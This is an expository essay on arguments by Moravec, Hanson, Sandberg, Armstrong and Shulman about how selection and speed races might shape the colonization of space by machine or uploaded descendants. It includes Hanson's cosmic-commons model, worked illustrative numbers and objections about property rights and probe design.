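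Reputation could protect small Exes better if the Exes used it to enforce a rule against absorbing unwilling neighbours. If they all refused to trade with anyone who broke the rule, a small Ex might be safe for as long as trade was worth more than its asteroid. The rule would still protect only matter that already had an owner, and everyone could go on taking the rest. The slanted gifts in the 1997 essay could also get around it, because a neighbour that had come to want its own absorption would not complain, and the absorber would keep its good reputation.

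A constitution could limit growth directly by making an Ex content with what it has. Moravec listed contentment, along with aggressiveness, fecundity, generosity and wanderlust, among the traits whose long-term effects no simulation could fully reveal. Since constitutions change slowly, a solar system full of contented Exes might stay contented for a long time. But if one became greedy, by accident or after long study, its neighbours would have stopped trying to keep up. To be safe, the others would need enough strength to stop it, and they might have to grow to get that strength.

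Mergers are the most promising of the limits because they can leave no rivals. If all the Exes combined, as the minds in *After Life* do, the merged being could stop growing whenever it liked, at least until it met another from elsewhere. By 1997 Moravec no longer expected merging to go that far. He thought distance, incompatible ways of thinking and deliberate choice would keep some minds separate, and that evolution would continue among them.

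### Hanson's uploads

In "If Uploads Come First", which *Extropy* published in 1994, Hanson described a form of competition that needs no predators. He supposed that uploading comes before anyone can build an intelligent machine from scratch. An extra worker then costs only as much as the computer that runs it. Whenever a job pays more than that, an upload who thinks such a life worth living can make a copy to take it, and wages fall until they barely cover the hardware. Even if most uploads hate the idea, the few who don't will soon outnumber them by copying themselves. If one willing upload and all its copies each made another copy every month, there would be a billion of them in two and a half years, provided someone supplied the computers. Hanson concluded that evolution would again strongly shape human values, and that most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short.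 He still expected total wealth to rise, and advised people to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, rather than try to delay them. His argument avoids the weak point in Moravec's because copies inherit everything and are very numerous. The competition he described can take place under ordinary property law, and it produces a population that can always use more energy and matter.

### Moravec's approval and Platt's objection

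Moravec welcomed this future. When Platt said the machines would bring about our demise, Moravec answered, "But I don't consider it a demise". He thought the robots would continue humanity as a new generation of children does. In his preview of *Robot* he wrote that people should give these children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He also expected the vast minds of the future to take an occasional interest in the past and re-create human history in full detail many times over, so that we would in a sense live again.

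Platt reported that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose had twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas. Platt himself asked about the rights of people who did not want any of this. Moravec replied that they would "get used to it" and should enjoy the wealth, and that nobody would force them. He said people would choose whether to buy a robot that cleaned the house, then one that learned, then one that seemed to love them.

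This answer covers only the early stages, when someone who dislikes robots can choose not to buy one. A family that never owned a robot would still be living on Earth when the machines arrived to convert it, and their neighbours, or a company that went bankrupt a century earlier, would have made the choice that mattered. Moravec also told Platt that people like him were mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, because progress happens to people much as evolution does, which would leave the buyers without much choice either.

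The comparison with children also conflicts with Moravec's account of competition. Parents can accept that their children will replace them partly because they expect the children to care about some of the same things. Moravec expected this of robots too, since they would start from our programming and keep the oldest parts of their constitutions. But he also argued that robots would drop human laws once they were out of reach, that a human mind would have to replace itself piece by piece to stay competitive, and that selection would determine which constitutions lasted. Publishers Weekly (1998) read *Robot* as suggesting that our robotic progeny might turn away from us "in behavior and motive". If Moravec was right about competition, he had little basis for expecting the winners to resemble us, though that expectation was much of his reason for welcoming them.

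## Hanson's model of the fastest colonists

Moravec's argument left open what kind of machine would prevail. Hanson thought the outcome would be much more predictable at the outermost edge of a wave of colonists. After enough generations, the colonists there would be the descendants of whoever moved outward fastest, whatever the first emigrants had wanted. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" he expressed this idea in equations and derived twenty-one results from them. The commons of the title are the unclaimed resources of space, which go to whoever arrives first.

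Hanson, in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, complained that technically minded futurists combined reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions", while economists who looked more than a few years ahead almost always ignored specific future technologies. He thought astronomers who wrote about aliens had a similar weakness. Some assumed that life fills every niche, and others that advanced beings outgrow the wish to expand. The existing mathematical models mostly treated settlers like a gas spreading through a room, with a fixed rule for how many leave as a place fills up. In Hanson's model, colonists choose when to leave, how far to fly and how fast.

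The central idea came from a remark by Carl Feynman. Hanson thanked Tipler and Sagan's co-author William Newman, among others, for comments. The two had disagreed about whether aliens would have filled the galaxy by now.

### A paper without a journal

Hanson announced a draft in March 1998, and the current version is dated 1 July 1998. Its title page gives his address as George Mason University, where he started only in August 1999, so he must have changed at least that page later. The abstract's emphasis also changed between March and July. It first ended with a prediction of "large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds", and later with quiet regions full of unused resources.

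In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, a message of 3 March, Hanson (1999) told the mailing list that the paper was at the "revise & resubmit" stage at *Icarus*, a planetary science journal, meaning that the editors had asked for changes without promising to publish it. It seems never to have appeared in any journal. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a book chapter that restates the model in words, Hanson (2008) still cited it as a working paper. In April 2022, his publication list on the George Mason University website showed 45 citations and no journal for the paper, and categorized it as neither peer reviewed nor edited. The same list marks his later paper on grabby aliens as peer reviewed.

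It isn't clear whether Hanson gave up on the revision or *Icarus* turned it down. He was still interested in the paper in October 2000, when he was sharing slides of a talk on it. The July version contains small errors that a journal might have caught. For example, the glossary defines one symbol as the chance that a seed lands on an occupied site, but the equations use it for the chance that the site is free. Errors like this don't affect the main argument, but readers have to check the mathematics themselves.

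### What the model assumes

An oasis is a place with usable resources, such as a star system, and a seed is a craft that one colony launches to found another. The selection argument needs four things to be true:

1. Colonists want different things, or what they want can change over the generations.
2. Each colony can act on its own wishes.
3. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it.
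4. The wave has spread for long enough, without running into another one, for selection to have sorted the colonists at its edge.

If every colony wanted to go slowly and passed that wish on perfectly, there would be no variation for selection to act on. A colony could also take its time if it owned the oases ahead of it. Hanson thought such ownership would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, though how far colonists could coordinate is itself a large question.

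For simplicity, he also assumed that there is only one kind of resource, that oases are alike and evenly scattered, and that seeds fly much further than the distance between neighbouring oases. In the model, a seed whose target is already taken is too weak to try another. Later in the paper he allowed for oases of different quality, and most of his results still held.

In October 2000, Hanson defended the model's assumption that technology has stopped improving. He argued that at current rates of progress, people should get very close to the physical limits within a thousand years, which is short compared with the time a wave takes to spread. The model would also work if inventors near the centre broadcast their discoveries outward at the speed of light, so that every colony received them. He added that the model requires only that faster seeds take more resources, and would hold even if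 light speed were not the limit on travel.

### Why colonists at the edge have nothing to spare

A generation lasts from the landing of one seed to the landing of its offspring. If a colony grows for *s* years and then sends seeds a distance *x* at speed *v*, the generation takes *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years, and the colonists advance at an average speed of *x*/*T*. The number of successful arrivals that each colony can expect is

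*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources the colony has at launch, after paying for its launching equipment, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. *R* grows the longer the colony waits, and *A* grows with the distance the seeds have to fly.

At the edge, almost every oasis ahead is free, so a seed that survives the flight almost always finds one to settle. Hanson argued that colonists there must end up using the strategy that maximizes *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more. If *G* were less than 1, each generation would be smaller than the last and the colonists would die out.

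Numbers make it easier to see why *G* doesn't stay above 1. Hanson gave none, and in October 2000 he was still asking on the mailing list for somebody with an engineering mind to estimate the growth, cost and survival of seeds, so the figures here are invented. Suppose seeds travel at half the speed of light, each costs one unit, and about 37 per cent (1/*e*) survive each 10 light years of travel.

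A colony with 1,000 units after 100 years could aim at oases 46 light years away. One seed in a hundred would survive, so the colony would found ten others, and its descendants would multiply tenfold every 192 years while advancing at 0.24c. But one of those descendants might aim at oases 69 light years away, where only one seed in a thousand survives. That branch would never grow in number, but it would advance at 0.29c, and after 10,000 years it would form the edge of the expansion, about 500 light years ahead of the others. As long as colonists at the edge have more than one surviving seed per launch, some of them can go faster by accepting fewer survivors, so competition pushes the number of survivors per launch down toward one.

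The best time to launch depends on how the colony grows. Suppose it can afford 10 seeds after 50 years, 1,000 after 100 and 10,000 after 200, and always flies as far as it can while expecting one survivor:

| Launch after | Seeds | Distance flown | Time per generation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 10 | 23 light years | 96 years | 0.24c |
| 100 years | 1,000 | 69 light years | 238 years | 0.29c |
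| 200 years | 10,000 | 92 light years | 384 years | 0.24c |
| 100 years, half the seeds diverted | 500 | 62 light years | 224 years | 0.277c |

The fastest colonists stop for 100 years at each oasis before launching new seeds. Those who launch after 50 years can't fly far, and those who wait 200 years spend too long at each stop. Even the fastest colonists advance much more slowly than their seeds fly, because of the stops. If their seeds flew at the speed of light and everything else stayed the same, they would still advance at only 0.41c.

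The last row describes colonists who also launch after 100 years but spend half their seeds on something else, such as art, science or a comfortable life. Survival falls by half every 7 light years, so with half as many seeds they need to make each flight only 7 light years shorter to expect the same number of survivors. But this loss recurs with every generation. After 10,000 years they are about 130 light years behind, nearly two full flights, and the oases they reach have long been occupied or used. If they instead fly the full 69 light years with 500 seeds, they average half a survivor per launch, and after ten generations their numbers will have fallen by a factor of about a thousand.

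No colony in this example attacks another. The colonists who divert half their seeds may be happier than those who don't, but they aren't at the edge. In 2008 Hanson described life at the edge as "rapacious and hardscrapple", as hard as that of most wild animals today, though he thought colonists there could still find value and happiness. He wrote that he was neither praising this future nor warning against it.

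### One survivor per launch

Hanson first finds that, on average, exactly one of the seeds that a colony launches from the edge survives to found another colony. In the example, 999 out of 1,000 are lost. Many plants likewise scatter thousands of seeds, of which about one grows up to scatter its own.

A colony that launches 1,000 seeds, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving, averages one survivor but has none about 37 per cent of the time. After 42 generations, or about 10,000 years, only about one family line in 22 would still exist, but the surviving lines would have branched enough to keep the total steady. The argument therefore needs many colonies at the edge, because a single family following the winning strategy would probably die out.

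Hanson used the large number of seeds to justify treating colonists as indifferent to risk. If many widely separated seeds inherit the same habits, their independent accidents average out, and selection favours the habit with the best average result. He admitted that this reasoning fails for dangers that strike a whole region together, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with a wave of colonists from elsewhere.

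A wave that spreads in all directions also needs slightly more than one survivor per launch, because its surface keeps growing. With flights of 69 light years, it needs about 1.14 at 1,000 light years from home and about 1.01 at 10,000 light years, where treating the edge as flat makes little difference.

### When to leave, what to build and how long to wait

If the risk per light year is constant, colonists at the edge don't launch until their growth has started to slow. The colony in the example grows tenfold in its first 50 years, a hundredfold in the next 50, and only tenfold in the century after that. Colonists who left at 50 years would miss the fastest growth. The best time to launch is when the current growth rate has fallen to the average rate since landing, because every extra year after that lowers the average. Ecologists use much the same rule for an animal deciding when to leave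 one berry patch for the next.

Hanson applied this to our own solar system, where economic growth has tended to speed up over history. Colonists with the preferences that selection would eventually favour would wait to leave until growth began to slow. In 2000 Hanson added that resources spent on leaving early would probably earn less than resources left to grow with the solar system's economy and technology. But selection can't have shaped the first people to leave, since the competition starts with them, so the model gives no reason to expect them to wait. They may leave much too early because they like the idea.

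Hanson calculated that, at a constant risk per light year, a trillion ordinary seeds are equivalent to a million seeds that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far. Halving the risk per light year reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root. In his example, a colony would need about 32 of the tougher seeds instead of 1,000 to expect one survivor at 69 light years, so it could spend up to 32 times the resources on each. If the tougher seeds took no more resources to build than ordinary ones, the colony could fly 138 light years at a time and advance at 0.37c. Engineers at the edge would therefore gain more from better shielding than from almost any increase in the number of seeds.

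Colonists in the model have "infinite patience" for investments that keep up with the wave, but are very impatient about anything that stays where it is. If 100 years is exactly the best time to launch in the example, a landing at a given place near the edge loses about 7 per cent of its value with every year of delay, while a landing one light year further out is worth about 27 per cent more. These two effects cancel if each year of delay moves the landing 0.29 light years further out, which is how far the wave moves in a year. A project could therefore take a million years to produce results without losing any value, provided that it produced them at the edge. A telescope that helped people at home in fifty years' time would be a poor investment by comparison.

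### Colonists who fall behind

Some colonists use the best strategy and still fall behind because a launch is late or a seed lands short. Most of the colonized universe will eventually be far behind the edge, so these colonists affect the general appearance of space more than the leaders do. Hanson assumed that they inherit their ancestors' desire to have descendants near the edge. In his equations, the value they place on a landing depends on how many seeds it will deliver to the next place, the chance that a seed finds a free oasis there, and the value of landing there.

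As the good oases fill up, the followers stay longer at each stop, settle on worse sites and use more resources to find out which sites are free. If nine in ten oases are occupied, a seed that chooses at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding a free one. By Hanson's formula, instruments that correctly identify every free oasis and nine in ten occupied ones raise that chance to about 53 per cent. But both the instruments and the waiting use up resources. Each generation delivers more seeds than the one before and, on average, falls further behind the leaders.

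The worked example's assumption of a constant risk per light year fails for these followers. Under that assumption, a seed would always do better to fly past a crowded region than to land in it, so none would ever land, which Hanson called "a nonsensical result". His account of the followers works only if the risk rises during the flight or the colonists are less willing to gamble.

In the example, colonists at the edge leave once their growth drops to about 7 per cent a year. Hanson showed that the followers will accept slower growth than the leaders but still have a minimum rate, provided that every flight carries some risk and seeds have a top speed. Colonies growing more slowly than this minimum would rather launch what they have. If the main launch slows local growth further, any settlers who remain may also want to leave as soon as possible.

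### What the wave leaves behind

Hanson expected colonists to use whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a colony that can launch more seeds, and to ignore the rest. He compared them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and mostly spares the thick trunks. Barrow and Tipler had predicted almost the opposite in 1986, that colonists would completely exhaust the material resources they passed.

In 1999 Hanson gave comets as a possible example. If seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, a wave might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets. The asteroids would still be useful. A colony that could grow by 5 per cent a year on them would double every 14 years, which would be very fast for a human economy. But that would be too slow at the edge of the wave in the worked example, and colonists who stayed would fall behind the leaders.

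The leaders waste more when the best resource is better. In October 2000 Leitl imagined seeds that weighed well under 100 kilograms and needed only days or weeks to copy themselves. If a colony in the example could produce its 1,000 seeds in one year instead of 100, the wave would advance at nearly 0.5c. Colonists at the edge would leave as soon as their resources were growing by less than a thousandfold a year, so they would find almost nothing in a star system worth staying for.

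Selection would work against large projects like Dyson spheres because they take too long to build, so stars could burn without anyone collecting their light. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson wrote that a long race for the frontier would not select for Matrioshka brains the size of solar systems, although settled colonists elsewhere might build them. The model therefore supports the claim that expanders come to dominate the frontier, but it also gives a reason to doubt that they would convert everything they reached into computers.

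Hanson thought this could explain why the sky looks so natural. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that matter radiating at about room temperature absorbed less than 1 per cent of each star's light. Radio astronomers had listened to 209 such stars without hearing anything as strong as the Arecibo radar, then the most powerful transmitter on Earth. Both results fit a region that colonists passed through long ago, since any who remained would be trying to catch up with the edge rather than building visible structures or talking to us.

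The model also leaves some good oases untouched, because colonists stop trying to land when the chance of success gets too low. Hanson suggested that our solar system might be one of these. But this may protect very few oases. If the richest oasis could supply enough resources for 10,000 seeds, even blind landings could remain worthwhile until only about one oasis in 10,000 was free, and better instruments would keep landings worthwhile for longer. Our system could be a rare exception, but the model alone makes that unlikely. It is more plausible that colonists stopped here briefly and took something whose absence we haven't noticed.

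Hanson (2001) included this possibility in *Fourteen Wild Ideas*, suggesting that aliens had a colony near here billions of years ago and left in a hurry, "taking everything of portable value with them". He thought at least a third of the fourteen ideas were likely true. The idea listed just before this one was that the nearest intelligent aliens are many millions of light years away, which would explain the quiet sky without any wave.

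### Four things astronomers could look for

Hanson listed four kinds of evidence that a wave had passed:

1. A "wall" of new colonies should be visible at some distance from us.
2. Resources that support very fast growth should be missing nearby, with a sharp cut-off at some rate of growth.
3. There should be rubbish where those resources used to be, perhaps including old mines and seed launchers.
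4. There may be remains of seeds that failed in flight, or exhaust from the ones that didn't.

If a wave passed here a billion years ago and kept up the example's 0.29c, the wall would now be 290 million light years away, but we would see it at only about 225 million, because the light from its later positions has not reached us yet. These figures leave out the expansion of the universe and the harder conditions between galaxies, where colonists would probably have to slow down. The wall's brightness would depend on how much radiation new colonies give off, which nobody knows.

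The missing resources would be the most distinctive evidence, because ordinary physical processes would not be expected to remove exactly the materials that suit self-replicating machines. To detect their absence, however, astronomers would need to know how fast the best possible machine could grow on each material and how much of that material should have formed naturally. Blenkinsop (1999), a member of the list, complained that the idea remained "nebulous" without some notion of what the scarce resource was. He wondered about nuggets of antimatter, magnetic monopoles and miniature black holes. His complaint seems fair, because unless the resource is specified, almost any sky could be said to lack something.

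Rubbish and failed seeds would be easier to recognize, but Hanson gave reasons why we might not find them. Colonists who recycled well would leave little rubbish, and most failed seeds might drift on until they hit the system they were aimed at. Failing to find either would therefore hardly count against the theory, although an abandoned launcher would be excellent evidence for it. Of the four, a reliable failure to find any wall would damage the theory most, especially if somebody first estimated how visible a wall should be.

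### Slower waves and people who stay

The most serious omission Hanson admitted was of slower colonists, who might follow the first wave and live on what it had left. They could set out from the same home world or descend from first-wave colonists whose preferences had changed. If the second wave moved at 79 per cent of the speed of the first, it would eventually fill about half as much space, since 0.79 cubed is roughly 0.49. Predictions that ignored the second wave could still be reasonable for most of the colonized volume only if that wave were substantially slower. Hanson also said that he had not properly modelled attitudes to risk, property rights and other kinds of coordination, uneven conditions between the stars, or gradual changes in colonists' preferences.

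Members of the list kept returning to the slower colonists. In March 1998 one correspondent said that the pioneers would produce "squatters" by mutation, and that other squatters would soon follow them. Hanson found this plausible but had not modelled it. When Hal Finney suggested in March 1999 that a second wave might be adapted to the leftovers of the first, Hanson agreed and said there might be a third and a fourth. In 2000 Hanson accepted that life would probably fill every niche eventually, but maintained that this might take longer than people expected. For a region to fill up, some people must want to leave home, and some of those selected to keep moving must also have descendants who want to stop. He guessed that most of the settlers would instead come from slower waves out of the original home, but he couldn't say how much slower without the missing estimates of growth, cost and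 survival.

This concession weakens his explanation of the quiet sky. Even a slow wave, moving at a hundredth of the speed of light, would cross the galaxy in a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. If the first colonists came through billions of years ago, as Hanson suggested in 2001, the later ones have had plenty of time to arrive.

By 2008 Hanson had found another problem. Colonists can stay competitive for a long time while leaving a tiny fraction of their resources behind, and the people who stay with those resources can settle and develop the oasis. Even if this happened at only a few oases, their inhabitants would later send seeds to the empty ones nearby. He concluded that these stragglers would change the regions behind the wave from "dead and empty to lively and full".

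In the worked example, diverting seeds slows colonists only slightly. Those who divert half their seeds are 130 light years behind after 10,000 years, and those who divert 1 per cent are less than 2 light years behind. The 1 per cent group would take about 390,000 years to fall back by the length of one flight, and by then the wave would have travelled 113,000 light years, further than the width of the galaxy. Given the ordinary luck of launches and landings, they would be hard to tell from the leaders.

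Hanson could now explain how an earlier wave of colonists fit with the sky we see only by suggesting that the inhabitants might be hiding from powerful long-range weapons. He expected developed oases to be easy to defend and hard to capture, so the first to settle one could hold it for a very long time. The settlers' character would depend on which colonists had happened to leave somebody behind, and he thought their habits could be "somewhat arbitrary".

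## Objections to the claim that speed must win

The fastest colonists will come to hold the frontier only if nobody can restrain them, the race lasts for many generations, and colonists with other aims have to travel noticeably slower. Critics began challenging these conditions within a week of Hanson's announcement. Hanson never claimed to be sure of them, and in "The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier" he gave "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

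### Policing the frontier

In Hanson's model, an empty oasis goes to whichever seed lands first. In March 1998 Wei Dai, a cryptographer on the Extropians list, asked what would change if colonists could enforce property rights. Dai thought the case of perfect rights was fairly simple. Colonists would divide up space before leaving home, and each could settle its share at its own pace.

Hanson answered that the hard part would be catching people who broke the agreement. Without property rights, colonists in his model already move as fast as they can sustain, so rights that had any effect would slow them down. "Sooners" could then get ahead by breaking the agreement. Americans used the word for settlers who slipped into Oklahoma before the land was legally open. The resources needed to catch a sooner grow roughly exponentially with the sooner's lead. In the earlier worked example, each extra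 23 light years of flight takes ten times as many seeds. By the time anyone arrived to punish the sooner, its seeds would have left years earlier for unknown destinations.

Dai proposed that the enforcers be other colonists in the same area, who would attack the descendants of violators wherever they met them. Hanson replied that they would have to attack every probe that couldn't prove it came from a legitimate oasis, and that a lineage that stayed ahead of the law-abiding colonists might not care. A digital signature might make a probe's ancestry easy to check, but a seed at the very front never meets anyone who could check it.

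How fast a sooner gets away depends on how strict the rules are. Suppose the rules let everyone spend half their seeds on other things, so that law-abiding colonists in the example advance at 0.277c instead of 0.29c. A sooner then needs about 1,800 years to gain 23 light years. If the rules halved the speed of the wave, it would need only about 160 years, less than one generation. Neighbours might well enforce a mild rule, but they would have almost no time to react to someone breaking a severe one.

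Dai also suggested that colonists with a common ancestry might hold large stretches of the frontier, so that violations would occur only where two such regions met. Hanson agreed that this could make enforcement easier inside a region, but thought the colonists in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai answered that this pressure would affect only the borders, and that the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last and said somebody would have to work out a model.

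A rough calculation supports his doubt. Suppose a region 10,000 light years wide advances at 0.277c between two neighbours that advance at 0.29c. By Pythagoras's theorem, a neighbouring colonist travelling diagonally at 0.29c can keep level with the slower front while moving sideways into the space ahead of it at about 0.086c. Neighbours closing in from both sides would cut the region off in about 58,000 years, after it had advanced only about 16,000 light years. Dai's fast borders could prevent this by keeping the neighbours out. But the region's own border colonists could then fan out in front of its slower interior, and the region would have to stop them.

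Hanson thought some cooperation could survive at the frontier. In the 2008 chapter he described "threads", groups of colonists and their descendants who keep out predators and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads that did this well would slowly take over more of the frontier. Selection favours this kind of cooperation because it makes a group faster, an advantage that an agreement to slow down lacks.

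Hanson admitted to Dai that he liked the lawless case partly because it let him predict behaviour "purely from a selection effect". If property rights could change what colonists did, their behaviour would depend on what they valued, and he didn't know how to predict that. This is a sensible reason to study the lawless case first, but not evidence that the frontier will be lawless.

### How many generations the race lasts

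Selection needs many generations to turn small advantages into large ones. Suppose 1 per cent of colonists leave 10 per cent more descendants in each generation than the rest. Their descendants make up only 1.3 per cent of the population after three generations, but more than 99 per cent after a hundred. Colonists who fly 69 light years at a time need over 1,400 generations to cross the galaxy, which is enough for selection to have this effect.

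In 2008 Hanson explicitly assumed that no seed could reliably and rapidly travel a million light years in a single voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that probes could travel billions. Their plan has four steps:

1. Automated machines take Mercury apart and turn half of it into a swarm of solar collectors. The first collectors power the mining of material for more, so the work takes about 31 years.
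2. Fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns or lasers, fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach.
3. Each probe coasts for most of the journey, slows down, lands on something like an asteroid and builds copies of itself from the rock.
4. The copies build another swarm of collectors and launch probes at nearly every star in the new galaxy.

The part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this figure by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and uses sunlight to build an oak. They worked out four versions of the launch, which differ mainly in how the probe slows down:

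| Method of slowing down | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kilograms | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket, only the expansion of the universe | 1 kilogram | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

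The times are based on a swarm that captures a third of the Sun's output and launchers that waste half of the energy they receive. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design that Freitas published in 1980, collecting the energy would take about 750 to 11,400 years. That is still short compared with flights lasting billions of years.

Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that two or three generations of probes could settle nearly every star within reach. If they are right, selection has hardly any time to work, and the settled universe will reflect the aims of whoever launched the first probes. They claim that a civilization with a few star systems would have enough energy for such a project many times over, though they don't predict that anyone will divert a whole star's energy to it.

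The design is vulnerable to dust, because at 0.99c a grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about 31 probes would have to leave for each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and rounded this up to 40. But the number grows exponentially with dust density. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains as they assumed, reaching each distant galaxy would take about 700 trillion probes. The slower versions would take fewer than two probes per galaxy, or at most about a thousand with ten times as many grains. More dust would therefore probably force the builders to accept a lower speed rather than go back to short hops.

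One critic later objected that a probe that stays dormant during the voyage wastes that time. A better probe would gather material and copy itself on the way, so that a fleet reached every part of the target galaxy at about the same time. Even if a dormant probe arrived 10,000 years before the fleet, its descendants could have spread at most 10,000 light years by the time the fleet arrived, in a galaxy perhaps 100,000 light years across. The probes that copied themselves could also improve their designs on the way. The critic expected so many copies, racing each other, to burn a large share of the reachable universe as rocket fuel.

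Probes that copied themselves while travelling near light speed would restore the many generations that Hanson's argument needs, but the copying would take an enormous amount of energy. Accelerating one kilogram of collected matter to 0.99c takes about as much energy as six kilograms of matter would release if converted entirely to energy. When a reader raised this problem, the critic replied that the probes might stop only occasionally to refuel.

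Occasional stops do extend a probe's range, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light can reach about 4 billion light years. A stop every billion years to restore its speed extends this to about 7.5 billion. Stopping more often would add little, since even restoring its speed continuously would add only another 0.2 billion.

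Selection also requires the colonists to differ. Leitl predicted that mutation would turn some pioneers into squatters, but Hanson wasn't sure how much such machines would mutate. If they copied themselves perfectly, few of the pioneers' descendants would become settlers, but selection could also act only on the differences among the first emigrants. Even without mutation, slower settlers from the home system could end up with most of the material behind the frontier, although they never reached the frontier first.

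### How much speed costs

Hanson's title, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", suggests that the race would use up a great deal of what it was for. Sandberg tried to calculate how much. Suppose a civilization can convert matter completely into energy, makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The probes then travel at

*v* = *c* √(1 − *f*²)

If half the resources go on energy, the probes reach 0.87c, compared with 0.995c if nine-tenths do. Using the larger share makes the probes 15 per cent faster but leaves the builders with four-fifths fewer of them.

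A rival might still make that sacrifice, because a small difference in speed can decide who arrives first. Sandberg found that when two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one can take everything by sending equally heavy probes to the same targets and using its extra resources to make them faster. If the poorer group concentrates on a few targets, the richer group can do the same, so the poorer group's best hope is to keep its plans secret.

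A group with fewer resources can also improve its position by taking nearby ones first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends a probe at 0.83c to a target 200 light years away, where it arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 0.55c, so its probe would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby systems and uses their energy for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources before that launch. The richer group loses only because it neglected the nearby systems, which it could have reached first.

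This early harvest need not be large. Collisions with dust and gas limit how fast a probe can usefully go, and the resources within reach grow with the cube of the distance, so doubling the radius gives a group eight times as much. Sandberg calculated that a launch with a hundred million times the energy of one at 0.87c would require harvesting a region only 464 times as wide. That region would still be very small compared with the space the probes could reach, so he concluded that large-scale settlement need not waste much.

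Groups racing to colonize space also don't have to leave immediately. Over a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Groups that expect their technology to improve would do better to wait until it stops improving, unless they hope to surprise a stronger rival.

Sandberg's conclusion depends on two assumptions about what happens after settlers land. The first is that they can keep what they have claimed, because they could destroy it rather than surrender it, leaving an invader with nothing. The second is that groups can't enforce agreements over very large distances, and he warned that bad rules at the start could therefore still lead to enormous waste.

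### The price of caring about something else

In the worked example, colonists who spent half their seeds on art, science or comfort fell steadily behind. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that they could avoid this by postponing everything except expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that set out at about the same time. The "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible, while the "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts until they reach the furthest accessible galaxies, and only then start using resources for what they care about.

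Their probes have to carry instructions to do this, which adds mass. But a probe already needs an artificial intelligence, maps of the sky and a great deal of engineering knowledge. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might increase its stored data by one part in a billion. Since the data is only a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

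These are guesses, but a design by Armstrong and Sandberg suggests they are, if anything, too cautious. Armstrong and Sandberg considered storing data in diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as the ones and zeros. At that density, a thousand pages of instructions would weigh less than a hundredth as much as a bacterium. The probe could even carry a single order to obey later messages from home.

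Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to still burn resources during the race whenever the extra speed increased the amount they could eventually turn into good lives. But they would have no reason to burn the last reachable galaxy, because there is no frontier beyond it, and they could cut back on wasteful gains in speed well before they got there. A Locust cares only about the next landing, so it has no use for a galaxy from which it can't expand.

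Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep much of the resources left unburned in the race if they controlled a large share of the first frontier. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another participant replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who is patient enough.

The program would have to survive a very long trip, but computers preserve information well. If a probe keeps three copies of its instructions and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular bit wrong, the chance that most copies have that bit wrong is about three in a trillion. The builders would have to worry more about whether the probe still interpreted its instructions the same way after redesigning itself many times.

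### Why the starting point matters

A hundredth of a light year is a trivial loss if each civilization expands into its own part of the universe. Two lineages in the same wave are in a different position, because the faster one can spread sideways in front of the slower one, as in the case of Dai's regions. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the losses after the faster colonists have travelled 10 billion light years are:

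| Loss of speed | Distance behind | How far the faster colonists can spread sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 14,000 light years |
| 1 part in a million | 10,000 light years | 14 million light years |
| 1 part in a hundred | 100 million light years | 1.4 billion light years |

A civilization that is one part in a million slower than its rival, and starts a billion light years away from it, loses a strip along the border that is very thin compared with its territory. But if a family of colonists that much slower than its neighbours held a patch of frontier only 1,000 light years wide, the neighbours on both sides could cut it off after the frontier had advanced about 350,000 light years. If the family were 1 per cent slower, they could cut it off within about 3,500 light years.

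Luck matters more than speed when the difference in speed is as small as one part in a trillion. Shulman noted that the distances between stars vary and that some probes will hit meteorites, and such chance differences would push a lineage forward or back by far more than a hundredth of a light year. He also gave an example in which the handicap would eventually be decisive. If the two civilizations started 10 light years apart and could keep going for a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything. In our universe, the race must stop after some billions of light years, because cosmic expansion carries more distant galaxies out of reach.

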